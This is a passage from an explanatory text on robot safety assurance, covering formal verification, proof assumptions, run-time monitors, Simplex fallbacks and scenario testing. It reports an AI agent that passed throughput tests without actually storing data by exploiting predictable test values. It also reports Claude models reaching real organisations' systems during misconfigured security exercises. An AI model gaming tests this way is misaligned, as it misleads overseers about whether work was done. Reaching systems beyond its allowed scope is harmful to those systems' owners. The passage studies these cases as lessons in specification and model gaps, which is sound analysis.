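Evidence from a physical robot is limited to one case. The robot had to use a fan to move a domino into a marked area without knowing the wind's strength or the dominoes' weights. After two gusts, it worked out that the heavier domino would not move far enough by itself, so it stood the lighter one upwind to fall and knock the other along. It predicted a slide of 10.1 ± 2.3 cm, and the domino slid 9.9 cm. The researchers had supplied the shapes of the objects and the features to measure, which a robot in an unfamiliar building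 would have to work out for itself.

Keeping track of uncertainty mattered most where a mistake was permanent. In one task, the robot had to release balloons tied to a box so that the box floated at the right height without a balloon bursting on the ceiling. EMPIRIC solved all five runs. A version that did not estimate uncertain values from its data solved two, and one that ignored uncertainty solved three. All five of their failures were burst balloons. However, EMPIRIC learned by making mistakes in training tasks that it could restart, and a robot working near people often cannot safely learn that way.

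## Formal verification: what a proof covers and what it assumes

In formal verification, engineers try to prove mathematically that a system has some property, such as never hitting an obstacle, in every situation their model allows, rather than testing it in a sample of situations. The proof does not cover situations that the model leaves out.

### Model checking and theorem proving

A model checker is a program that explores everything a system could do. The engineer describes the system as a set of states and the possible steps between them. This description is like a planner's action model, but it can also include steps taken by other people and machines. If the delivery robot can be in any of 20 places, each of 3 doors can be open or closed, the lift can be at any of 5 floors, and the tray can be aboard or not, there are 20 × 2³ × 5 × 2 = 1,600 states, which a computer can search in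 an instant. Adding ten more yes-or-no facts would make about 1.6 million states, and this rapid growth limits how much detail a model can contain.

The engineer writes the required property in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. G *p* means that *p* is true at every moment, and F *p* means that it is true now or at some later moment. "The robot never enters an empty lift shaft" becomes

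G (lift is at another floor ⇒ robot is outside the shaft).

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model checker either confirms that every possible execution satisfies the property or produces a counterexample, a sequence of steps that violates it. Here a counterexample might be that the lift arrives and opens its doors, somebody upstairs calls it away, and the robot then drives in. The checker can find this sequence only if the model includes calls from upstairs. If the lift in the model moves only when the robot calls it, the check succeeds even though the danger remains.

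Theorem proving can handle quantities with infinitely many possible values, such as speeds and distances. A person, usually with help from software, derives the property from the model in logical steps, and a program checks each step. One proof can then cover every speed at which a robot might travel.

### A valid proof on a wet floor

Suppose a robot is moving at speed *v* when it detects an obstacle. Its brakes take effect after a delay *t* and then slow it by at least *b*. It stops within a distance of

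*d* = *vt* + *v*² ÷ 2*b*.

At 2 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 s and braking of at least 2 m/s², the stopping distance is at most 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 metres. A robot that starts to react when an obstacle is 1.5 metres away is therefore provably safe, with 10 cm to spare.

On a wet floor that allows braking of only 1 m/s², the robot needs 0.4 + 2.0 = 2.4 metres to stop, and it hits the obstacle at about 1.3 m/s. The proof is still valid, but it does not apply here because it only shows that the robot stops in time if the brakes achieve at least 2 m/s².

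The calculation also depends on the delay before braking. With a delay of 0.3 s, the robot would need 1.6 metres to stop, even on a dry floor. The calculation also assumes that the obstacle is stationary, but a person walking towards the robot at 1 m/s would cover 1.2 metres while it was stopping. Finally, it assumes that the sensors detect the obstacle. If they miss a glass wall, the robot will not start to brake.

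Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, express this pattern as a formula. Let *m* be the model and *x* the data behind it, and let *w* be the real machine and *e* the conditions it meets. Then

(*m* and *x* satisfy *Ĝ*) and (*A* holds for *w*, *e*, *m* and *x*) ⇒ (*w* and *e* satisfy *G*),

where *Ĝ* is the property in the model, *G* is the matching property of the real machine, and *A* stands for the assumptions. A proof can establish *Ĝ*, but *A* is partly a claim about the world, which somebody has to check by observation. Li and colleagues also require that an assumption be capable of being true. Otherwise the formula would hold for any machine at all, since an implication whose "if" part is false counts as true in logic.

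### How verified robots represent their surroundings

*Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) lists case studies that apply these methods to surgical robots, foraging swarms, pilotless aircraft and a domestic assistant. Another case study used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for machines that combine software decisions with continuous motion, to study a ground vehicle's navigation.

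Such studies usually model surroundings that are much simpler than a real building. Dinh and Holvoet's *A framework for verifying autonomous robotic agents against environment assumptions* describes models that reduce the surroundings to squares on a grid, points joined by lines, or a list of variables. In some studies of a home-care robot, a variable such as "the fridge door is open" could change at any moment. This is cautious because the proof then covers every order of events, but some of those orders could never occur, so the checker may report failures that are impossible in practice.

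Dinh and Holvoet instead write their assumptions about the environment as statements in temporal logic, and have the model checker test whether the assumptions together imply the property they want to verify. They tried this on the decision-making software of a drone that inspects pylons. The properties included that the drone always lands at its landing site and that it eventually visits every inspection point. The checker took a few seconds, and its counterexamples exposed possible failures the researchers had not thought of. The researchers used these counterexamples to work out which assumptions were missing.

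The assumptions are strong. The drone's altitude can fall to zero only when it carries out its "land" action, which excludes a crash. Its position can change only when it flies somewhere or an operator steers it, which excludes being blown sideways during a landing. For the drone to visit every point, the operator must never abort the mission, and after some point nothing may block the drone's way. These assumptions are reasonable for checking decision logic, but they mean that "always lands at its landing site" does not cover landings where wind pushes the drone off course. Dinh and Holvoet state the assumptions explicitly, so a reader can see this limit without studying the software.

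The drone's decision logic was a table of rules that a checker could read. Many recent robots use neural networks instead, and Manganaris and colleagues note that the 2019 survey by Luckcuck and colleagues left such systems largely unexamined. Properties of moving robots often involve numbers and deadlines, so researchers use signal temporal logic, which can express a requirement such as "the speed reaches zero within 1.2 seconds" and measure by how much a movement meets or misses it. Where a full proof is too hard, falsification searches for an input that makes the robot violate the property. If the search finds none, a violation may still be possible.

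### The assumptions behind published guarantees

Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024 on control, verification and run-time safety. They sorted the assumptions by topic, and the braking example contains at least one from each topic.

| What the assumption concerns | Share (%) | In the braking example |
|---|---|---|
| The model and how well it fits | 54 | The formula describes the robot's motion |
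| Other agents, faults, and supplied tools or data | 19 | The obstacle does not move |
| Physics, actuators, timing and starting conditions | 19 | Braking is at least 2 m/s²; the delay is 0.2 s |
| Sensing and perception | 9 | The robot detects the obstacle 1.5 m away |

Safety was the most common type of guarantee, at 27 per cent, but assumptions about perception accompanied safety guarantees less often than guarantees about performance or feasibility. This is worrying because the Uber and Cruise cars both failed to establish where a person was or how she was moving. Li and colleagues also found few explicit assumptions about neural networks, although many of the systems contained such networks.

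Many safety guarantees held only for certain starting conditions. The braking proof has the same limit, because it doesn't cover a person who steps out from a doorway one metre ahead.

These shares reflect the assumptions researchers wrote down, which may differ from those their proofs depended on. Li and colleagues suspect that many papers assume accurate sensing without stating it, and say that some perception assumptions are hidden inside general statements about the model. They also excluded research on human-machine interaction, so their low count of assumptions about human behaviour is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

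### Contracts between components

Few companies build every part of a robot, and assume-guarantee contracts can save them from repeating a whole proof whenever a supplier changes a camera. Each contract states what one component needs from its surroundings and what it provides in return. For the braking robot, the contracts might be as follows.

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Corridor is lit; obstacle is not glass | Reports an obstacle 1.5 m away within 0.10 s |
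| Computer | Camera reports the obstacle | Orders braking within 0.05 s |
| Brakes | Floor is dry | Slow the robot by at least 2 m/s², starting within 0.05 s |

The delays add up to 0.2 s, so the robot stops within 1.4 metres. If a new camera takes 0.2 s, the total rises to 0.3 s and the stopping distance to 1.6 metres. An engineer can work this out from the contracts alone, before fitting the camera. The inertial unit on Ariane 5 had no such contract, since its specification gave no limits on its use.

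The computer's assumption matches a guarantee from the camera, but no component guarantees that the floor is dry. Li and colleagues observe that assume-guarantee frameworks treat assumptions as statements to prove, which works for connections between components but not for the connection to a physical world that has not been formally specified. Someone has to keep the floor dry, measure whether it is dry, or design the system to work on a wet floor.

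### Building a controller from a specification

Engineers can also have a program build the controller, a method called synthesis. Manganaris and colleagues trace one form, reactive synthesis, to work on programs that continually respond to inputs, as robots do. Luckcuck and colleagues list case studies that include search and rescue, firefighting and a driverless car in a city.

Reactive synthesis treats control as a game between a robot and its environment. The environment may make any move that the assumptions allow, and the synthesis program searches for a strategy that lets the robot meet its specification whichever of those moves the environment makes. If it finds one, that strategy is the controller, and it is correct by construction.

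If no such strategy exists, the task is impossible under the stated assumptions. Suppose the delivery robot must eventually bring the tray to a ward upstairs, and people may use the lift whenever they like. They could keep it busy forever, so no controller can guarantee delivery. This result is more informative than a failed test because it shows that reprogramming the robot won't help. The hospital has to give the robot priority in the lift, accept a weaker guarantee, or add an assumption.

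Adding the assumption that the lift always comes eventually makes the task possible in the model. If the real lift breaks down, the robot may wait outside it indefinitely.

The specification is again an implication, so a controller can satisfy it by making the assumption false, for instance by parking the robot in the lift doorway, which keeps the lift from ever coming. Engineers therefore have to forbid behaviour that prevents the environment from meeting the assumptions.

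### Where the bugs were in verified systems

Formally verified software can still have bugs. The most direct evidence comes from distributed systems, groups of computers that keep copies of the same data and have to agree on it. Like proofs about robots, proofs about these systems depend on descriptions of things outside the verified code. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs found in three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, during a search that took more than eight months.

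| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code linking the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | The server erased its old backup before saving the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | A check tested a condition that was always true |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, the tool reported any program as correct |
| Protocol, the rules by which the computers agree | 0 | – |

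Several of the 11 bugs in the linking code came from inaccurate capability descriptions. Verdi's developers assumed that one call to the operating system would return a client's whole request, but a call can return just part of it. Chapar's developers assumed that the network would never lose or duplicate a message, but their transmission method allows both. In another case, code generated from a verified program ran out of memory and crashed because the proof did not cover memory use.

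One of the specification bugs was that IronFleet's specification did not require the server to avoid carrying out the same request twice. The server contained code to prevent this, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled that code by changing seven lines, the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known of the omission and did not consider it a bug.

The absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is strong evidence for verification, since protocols are hard to implement. Fonseca and colleagues found 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports from four mature unverified systems, at least one in each. They warn against comparing bug totals, because the verified systems were small research prototypes and the unverified ones were large products with many users.

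Most of the bugs were in components with only a few hundred lines of code, at the boundary between what the developers had proved and what they had assumed. A robot's developers also make assumptions about its sensors, its motors and the floor, so there is probably more room for such errors.

### Requirement gaps and model gaps

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that a proof cannot detect. A requirement gap is a difference between what people want and what the specification requires. For example, the braking robot might stop safely but block a fire exit because nobody specified that exits must stay clear. A model gap is a difference between the model and the real world, such as the wet floor. Quartey similarly points out that a plan can satisfy a specification that misrepresents the user's instruction.

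Their main example is an AI agent that had to speed up a data store. Its program achieved about six times the original throughput and passed every test without storing the data, because the test values were predictable and the program could generate them again on request. The requirements did not state that the store must keep whatever a client supplies, and the test environment wrongly represented real data as predictable.

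A wrong environment model can also mislead an agent directly. In 3 of 141,006 evaluation runs, Anthropic's Claude models reached the real systems of three organisations and treated them as part of the security exercises they had been given. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured.

Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify these gaps as closed in an open, changing world. Any formal description of the world is itself a model, so even a more detailed one may still omit something. They make an exception for tightly bounded problems. An 8-bit adder has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and a specification can state the correct sum for every one. Even then, a proof that the adder meets its specification covers only the arithmetic, not whether the chip overheats.

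This argument shows only that a gap cannot be ruled out, not that it is large or dangerous. For a robot in a fenced warehouse with a dry floor, the remaining gap may be small enough to accept.

### The dispute over "guaranteed safe AI"

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending this approach to very capable AI systems. They would give each system a quantitative safety guarantee, based on three components:

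- a world model, which predicts how the system's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from level 0 to level 5. At level 0 there is no explicit model, and the assumptions are implicit in the training data, as with the robots tested on the LIBERO benchmark. Level 3 requires models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited. Level 4 requires proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model because the guarantee holds in every possible world.

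Critics doubt that anyone can build an adequate world model for open environments. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) uses the Perseverance Mars lander as an example. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model does not solve the problem, because somebody must still show that the model matches reality.

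Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection and reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be a serious danger, accurate world models must be possible. That may be true, but the accurate model might exist only inside a neural network that nobody can interpret. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and interpretable.

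Another reply is to include the uncertainty in the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^*n*.

A robot that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. If ε is one in a million, the formula guarantees at least a 96 per cent probability of safety for that hour. If ε is one in 10,000, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 3 per cent. The true probability could be much higher, since a wrong prediction often does no harm. But ε has to be estimated from evidence outside the model, which is hard to do for conditions that nobody has thought of.

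The essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the proposal's co-authors, adds that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature is 20 or 40 degrees. The essay also recommends run-time monitors that switch to a backup controller when observations contradict the model.

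In the braking example, the proof would cover both dry and wet floors if the engineer assumed braking of only 1 m/s² and made the robot react at 2.4 metres. But if spilled oil reduced braking to 0.3 m/s², the robot would need about 7 metres. People are even harder to allow for. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling a person as a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for all of them. If anyone nearby may walk in any direction at up to 2 m/s, a person can cover 2.4 metres while the robot stops on a dry floor. The robot must then stay 3.8 metres away from everybody, which would make it nearly useless in a hospital corridor.

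In a fenced or otherwise controlled space, assumptions broad enough to be true often still let the machine do its job. For a busy street or hospital, the critics have the better argument, because the proposal does not show how to find assumptions that are both true and useful there.

Some of the criticism goes too far. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating entire human bodies. A reader commenting on the essay pointed out that the earlier proposals also included narrower aims, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This aim is much more realistic because it requires a list of pathogens and a proof about one machine, though it would not protect against a pathogen missing from the list.

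### What a proof achieves

A proof can rule out a whole class of errors within its model, including those caused by combinations of events that no tester would think to try. It also makes failures easier to investigate. If a verified robot hits an obstacle and the proof is sound, investigators can concentrate on the assumptions, the specification and the unverified parts.

A proof also requires engineers to state their assumptions precisely. The braking formula shows that the 1.5 metre margin is enough if the brakes can slow the robot by at least about 1.82 m/s², and that the robot would be safe on the wet floor at 1.5 m/s. These figures are much more useful to a hospital than a general warning about slippery floors.

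The same discipline might have prevented the Ariane 5 failure, because a proof that the horizontal bias would never overflow would have required stating an upper limit on the rocket's horizontal velocity. It might not have been enough for Schiaparelli, because a valid proof could have assumed the 15-millisecond saturation flag, and the lander would still have crashed.

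## Checking assumptions while the system runs

The braking proof applies only while the floor lets the robot decelerate at 2 m/s² or more. Nobody can prove that about a hospital corridor in advance, but the robot can check some of the proof's assumptions as it drives, using a program called a run-time monitor. To build one, engineers write the assumption as a condition on quantities the robot can measure at short intervals. They also need a rule for deciding when the condition has failed and a simpler, more trusted program, called a fallback controller, that takes over when it has.

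Some assumptions are much easier to check than others. Li and colleagues cite a safety proof that holds as long as no more than *k* of any *m* consecutive sensor readings are lost. A robot can check this by counting the missing readings. They also describe a common assumption for learned components, that the data a robot encounters follow the same distribution as its training data. A statistical test can detect a violation of this assumption, but it usually needs many readings.

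### Deriving a monitor from a proof

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive the condition to check from the verified model itself. Their running example is a water tank with a maximum level *m*. A controller measures the level *x*, chooses a flow *f* in litres per second (negative when draining), and runs again after at most *ε* seconds. The tank cannot overflow before the next check if

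−1 ≤ *f* ≤ (*m* − *x*) ÷ *ε*.

A theorem prover shows that every run of this model keeps the level between 0 and *m*.

The obvious monitor would check that the level is below *m*, but by the time that check fails, the tank has overflowed. ModelPlex instead checks whether the model can explain the change from one measurement to the next. It starts from the statement "some run of the model leads from the previous measurement to this one" and gives it to a theorem prover. The prover cannot prove this for every pair of measurements, because many pairs do not fit the model. But it can simplify the statement by reducing the endless loop to a single cycle, replacing the equation for the changing level with its solution, and discarding whatever is always true. The part it cannot prove becomes the monitor:

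−1 ≤ *f*⁺ ≤ (*m* − *x*) ÷ *ε*,  *x*⁺ = *x* + *f*⁺*t*⁺,  *x* ≥ 0,  *x*⁺ ≥ 0,  0 ≤ *t*⁺ ≤ *ε*.

Here *x* is the previous level, *x*⁺ the new level, *f*⁺ the chosen flow, and *t*⁺ the time since the last check. The difficult reasoning happens before the system runs, and the controller's computer only has to insert numbers.

Suppose a 10-litre tank holds 8 litres and the controller runs every 4 seconds. The controller may set the inflow to at most 0.5 litres per second. If it chooses 0.25, the level should be 9 litres at the next check. A reading of 9.5 litres does not match this prediction, so a valve may be leaking or the sensor may be wrong. The tank has not overflowed, and the fallback can still close the inlet.

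With real sensors, the equation would almost never hold exactly, so the monitor would trigger the fallback much too often. Engineers therefore add tolerances for sensor error, uneven flow and clock drift to the model, and prove that the model is safe with these tolerances included.

If the system started in a state the proof allows and every pair of measurements so far has passed, the whole run is one the model allows. All such runs are safe, so the current state is safe too. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a study of safety rules for self-driving cars, describes each new state as inheriting the safety proof. Passing these checks gives much stronger assurance than an ordinary alarm not going off, because the alarm may not be checking the right thing.

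It covers only the present, however. To cover the next few seconds, Mitsch and Platzer add a controller monitor, which checks each command before it reaches the actuators, and a prediction monitor. The prediction monitor checks whether the command would keep the system safe until the next check even if the physics departed from the model by a stated amount. The departure has to be limited because no controller can guarantee safety if the real system may behave in any way at all between checks. ModelPlex therefore replaces the assumption that the model is right with the weaker assumption that its error stays within a stated limit, which someone still has to justify.

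### Switching while the fallback can still work

ModelPlex hands over control the same way as Simplex, an older design that lets engineers use a controller they cannot verify. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the three parts of Simplex: an advanced controller that normally runs the machine, a verified baseline controller, and a decision module that switches between them. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), unlike Simplex, ModelPlex derives its monitors by proof and checks the whole model, including the physics, as well as the control commands.

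In Simplex, a state is admissible if it breaks no safety limit. It is recoverable if the baseline controller can keep the machine in admissible states forever from that point. A robot 10 cm from a wall and moving toward it at 2 m/s is in an admissible state, since it has not hit anything, but not a recoverable one, since it cannot stop in time.

For the braking robot at 2 m/s, a state is recoverable if the obstacle is at least the stopping distance of 1.4 metres away. A switching threshold of 1.4 metres would be too low, because the robot keeps moving between checks. A common solution is to shrink the recoverable region by the furthest the state can change between checks. If the decision module runs every 0.1 s, the robot covers 0.2 metres between checks, so the module must switch if the obstacle is closer than 1.6 metres. With a threshold of 1.5 metres, the robot could pass one check at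 1.51 metres and be at 1.31 metres by the next, too close to stop in time.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) instead describes a system that predicts where the advanced controller's command would take the vehicle in one control period, and switches controllers if that point lies outside the safe region. Its decision module then waits until the vehicle has stabilised before switching back. Without this wait, control could alternate rapidly between the two controllers.

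The switching condition relies on the same assumptions as the proof. On the wet floor, the recoverable distance at 2 m/s is 2.4 metres, so a module that switches at 1.6 metres hands over to a fallback that can no longer stop in time. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) reviews switching methods and concludes that safe switching is limited by how well engineers can describe the fallback's recoverable region. Simplex therefore protects against a bad controller much better than against a bad model of the floor. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee also fails if an operating-system fault crashes the decision module or the baseline controller.

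### What measured braking reveals about the floor

Deceleration, the drop in speed divided by the time it took, is the natural quantity for the braking robot to monitor. In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) extend ModelPlex to problems like this, where a disturbance such as wheel slip makes a command's actual effect differ from its intended one. They note that a car can estimate the difference only afterwards, from its change in speed.

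This monitor has nothing to measure while the robot drives at a steady speed. Suppose the robot is travelling at 2 m/s on the wet floor and detects an obstacle 1.5 metres ahead. The obstacle is 1.1 metres away when the brakes take effect. After another 0.1 seconds, the speed should be 1.8 m/s but is 1.9 m/s, and the monitor raises an alarm. The obstacle is now 0.9 metres away, but the robot needs 1.8 metres to stop. The alarm is correct but nearly useless, because the fallback is to brake and the robot is already braking as hard as the floor allows.

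Even that alarm requires accurate sensors. If each speed reading can be off by 0.05 m/s, a deceleration measured over 0.1 s can be off by 1 m/s², which is as large as the difference between the dry floor and the wet one. The robot would have to measure for more than 0.2 s to avoid false or missed alarms, and the longer it measures, the more stopping distance it uses up.

The monitor is more useful if the robot has already braked hard on the same floor, for instance before a corner. If it decelerated at only 1 m/s² there, it can limit its speed to 1.5 m/s, from which it can stop in time. Gentle braking reveals less, since achieving a commanded 0.5 m/s² shows only that the floor allows at least that much. Even if the robot tested its brakes every few metres, a test on a dry patch would not reveal a puddle beyond it. The monitor must also measure speed independently of the wheels, because slipping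 wheels can slow down as commanded while the robot keeps sliding.

Mitsch and Platzer's theorems reflect this difficulty. The monitor can replace an unsafe command before it takes effect, so the system can recover. But the monitor can detect a departure from the modelled physics only through its effects, and recovery is then guaranteed only if the fallback acts from the moment the departure begins.

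Monitors can also miss slow changes. In one of their examples, an aircraft measures the speed of another aircraft, which should stay constant at 0.5, with an error of up to 0.1 in each reading. Two correct readings can differ by 0.2, so a monitor that compares only successive readings accepts any smaller change, and the speed drifts for two steps before a larger jump triggers the alarm. A monitor that tracks the range of speeds consistent with all the readings so far detects the drift earlier. Both methods assume that the sensors stay within their specified error, which Schiaparelli's rotation sensor did not.

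### Two monitors on real robots

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) added a small, verified safety program to a wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites. Unverified software steers the robot, while the safety program reads its laser scanner and orders it to stop when anything is within 5 cm. In a simulated waste store, the safety program intervened so often that the researchers had to adjust the navigation settings. In the laboratory, they moved cones and barrels into the robot's way, and it stopped every time. They do not report the number of trials, so the result does not establish a detection rate.

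A model checker confirmed that whenever the safety program records that the robot is too close to something, it eventually records that the robot has stopped. This does not guarantee that the robot stops in time. The property sets no time limit, because the checker could not handle explicit times, and the program records "stopped" immediately after sending the command, much as a planner can record a tray as delivered while it is still in the robot. With the braking robot's delay and brakes, a 5 cm warning would be enough only at speeds up to 0.2 m/s.

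The safety program also shares its scanner and computer with the navigation software, so if the scanner misses a glass wall, both programs miss it. Benjumea and colleagues intend to separate the two systems eventually, ideally with different sensors and processors.

*Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that pairs a four-legged robot that has a camera with a small robot car that has none. One AI model describes the camera's view and another proposes what to do. A separate program then calculates every position each robot could reach in the next 1.5 seconds, allowing for disturbances, and approves a movement only if all those positions avoid obstacles, stay within a safe corridor and keep the robots apart.

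| Scenario | Decision cycles | Motion withheld (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Office, clear path | 720 | 43.6 |
| Stairwell | 361 | 100 |
| Corridor with a pedestrian | 421 | 52.3 |
| Following a person at close range | 451 | 62.1 |
| All | 1,953 | 60.2 |

The stairwell result shows the value of checking more than one condition. There was no object to hit, so the obstacle check passed every time, and only the corridor check kept the robot away from the stairs.

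The office result suggests many needless stops. The system rated 92 per cent of those cycles as safe but approved motion in only 56 per cent, so in at least 36 per cent of all office cycles it withheld motion despite rating the cycle safe. Dwedar and colleagues did not label which stops were necessary, so nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate. The number of cycles also makes the sample look larger than it is, because the system ran 30 cycles a second for only 65 seconds, and its decision changed only 31 times.

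The researchers estimate, but did not measure, a delay of about 1.2 seconds from camera image to command. In that time the robot would travel 11 cm at its average speed of 0.09 m/s, or 1.2 metres at its peak of 1 m/s. The safety check uses obstacles and corridors derived from the first AI model's description, so it cannot correct for a person whom that model consistently misses. The car depends on the same description and has no camera of its own to check it against.

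### Detecting failures of learned policies

A neural network that controls a robot arm has no written list of assumptions to monitor. Researchers therefore often train a second network to recognise failure. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, trained one on about 31,000 examples of successes and failures. It checks the plan before the robot starts and compares camera images from before and after each step. On three sets of real-world examples, it correctly judged whether a step had succeeded in 77 to 86 per cent of cases. Two of the sets also included plans, and it judged 70 per cent of them correctly in one set and 89 per cent in the other.

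Guardian then checked a robot arm on three tasks, with up to three retries after a detected failure. In half the trials, a person disturbed the scene by moving or swapping objects.

| Checker | Successes, undisturbed (of 60) | Successes, disturbed (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 9 |
| The same base model without failure training | 28 | 25 |
| Guardian | 44 | 38 |

The untrained checker helped when people interfered but made the robot perform worse when they did not. Pacaud and colleagues attribute this to the checker's poor ability to tell success from failure. A monitor can therefore do harm if it often interrupts a system that is working.

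As a robot improves, a larger share of its checker's alarms are false. Suppose a checker is right 77 per cent of the time about both successes and failures, and the robot fails at 10 of every 100 steps. The checker will catch about 8 of the 10 failures but also flag about 21 of the 90 successes as failures, so nearly three-quarters of its alarms will be false. An accuracy figure from a test with equal numbers of successes and failures does not show this.

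Guardian judges a step only after the robot has finished it, so it cannot warn of a bad movement in advance. With written reasoning, its most accurate setting, each judgement takes 4.3 seconds. That delay is acceptable when the robot has misplaced a cup, but not when a person's hand is in its path. Other detectors that Pacaud and colleagues describe use signals from inside the controlling network, such as unfamiliar internal patterns or inconsistent successive outputs. These signals are available during the movement and could give earlier warning, but a detector built on them works with only one kind of network.

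### Leaving the operational design domain

An ODD monitor checks whether a vehicle is within the limits its company has set. Location and road type are fairly easy to check against a map, but weather is harder. Waymo's limits exclude driverless operation when snow or ice on the roadway is "widespread", so a monitor needs a numerical threshold for "widespread" and a way to tell ice from water.

A system must also respond correctly to the conditions it detects. A Waymo car detected floodwater and drove into it anyway. Waymo then introduced weather-related restrictions, which can take effect hours ahead, while a camera gives seconds of warning. But because a forecast covers a whole district, the restrictions will also keep cars off many roads that stay dry.

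### When the fallback meets the same surprise

As with Hakuto-R's altitude readings, an alarm shows that the measurements and the model disagree, but not which is wrong. Mitsch and Platzer list several possible causes of a ModelPlex alarm, including a wrong command, unexpected physics, sensor error and use outside the intended environment. The best response may depend on the cause.

Both robot systems above stop when in doubt, which is usually sensible for a slow machine on a level floor. But Benjumea and colleagues warn that stopping may not be safe near a hazard. An aircraft cannot stop, so it needs a different fallback. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground by rolling and pulling up in a fixed manoeuvre. Cruise's pullover was meant as a safe response to a collision, but it dragged the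 woman under the car.

Engineers usually verify a fallback with a model too. If the alarm sounded because the world no longer fits the model, the proof that the fallback is safe may no longer apply. A fallback should therefore depend on as few of the same assumptions as possible. For the delivery robot, slowing down at the first sign of trouble is better than relying on a hard stop later. On spilled oil that limits braking to 0.3 m/s², the robot needs 7 metres to stop from full speed, but only about half a metre from 0.5 m/s.

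## Testing: simulation, road miles and conditions nobody listed

Engineers can set a speed limit for oily floors once they know that oil is a danger, and they find many such dangers by testing. They can take the system through a list of situations, have a program search a simulator for situations in which the system fails, or put the system into real operation and record what happens. The list contains only situations that somebody thought of. A search can also find unforeseen combinations, but only of quantities the simulator represents. Real operation can reveal any kind of danger, but rare ones take a long time to appear and may injure people when they do.

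### Scenario lists

A test scenario is usually refined from a sentence into a set of numbers. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) traces this method for self-driving cars to PEGASUS, a German research project, and names four levels of detail. For the delivery robot, these levels might look like this.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Functional (ordinary language) | A person steps out of a doorway in front of the robot |
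| Abstract (a form that software can read) | Person starts at doorway; person's path crosses robot's path |
| Logical (ranges of values) | Distance 1 to 5 m; walking speed 0.5 to 2 m/s |
| Concrete (one value each) | Distance 1.5 m; walking speed 1.2 m/s |

Testers can run only concrete scenarios. If a logical scenario has ten quantities and they try five values of each, they need 5¹⁰ runs, or nearly 10 million. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) points out that any such choice of values is arbitrary. Even running every combination would not give the probability of a crash on the road, so testers have no principled way to decide when to stop.

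Zhao and colleagues also compare scenario lists with tests drawn at random from ordinary driving, and prove that neither method is always better. Suppose a fault affects 1 in 10,000 driving situations and testers can run 10,000 tests. If they use a list, they divide the tests equally among 100 categories. The formulas give these results.

| Where the fault lies | Chance that the list misses it | Chance that random tests miss it |
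|---|---|---|
| In a listed category that makes up 0.1% of driving | Less than 0.01% | 37% |
| In a listed category that makes up 10% of driving | 90% | 37% |
| In a category that nobody listed | 100% | 37% |

In the first row, 100 of the listed tests fall in the rare category, compared with about 10 of the random ones. In the second row, about 1,000 of the random tests fall in the category, which gives them the advantage. The third row represents an incomplete environment model, where more tests from the same list would not help.

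The number of faults found is also a poor measure of progress. Zhao and colleagues note that fixing many faults that would each cause one failure every 5,000 years may improve safety less than fixing a few that would each cause one every 5 years.

### Searching a simulator for failures

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, used a program to search for failures of the driving software Apollo in a simulated copy of a test track in California. In each test, the car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian hesitated partway across the road and then went on. The program varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before pausing and how long they paused. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. Of 1,294 simulated tests, 2 per cent were unsafe, and the unsafe runs followed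 no simple pattern that a few hand-picked tests would have revealed.

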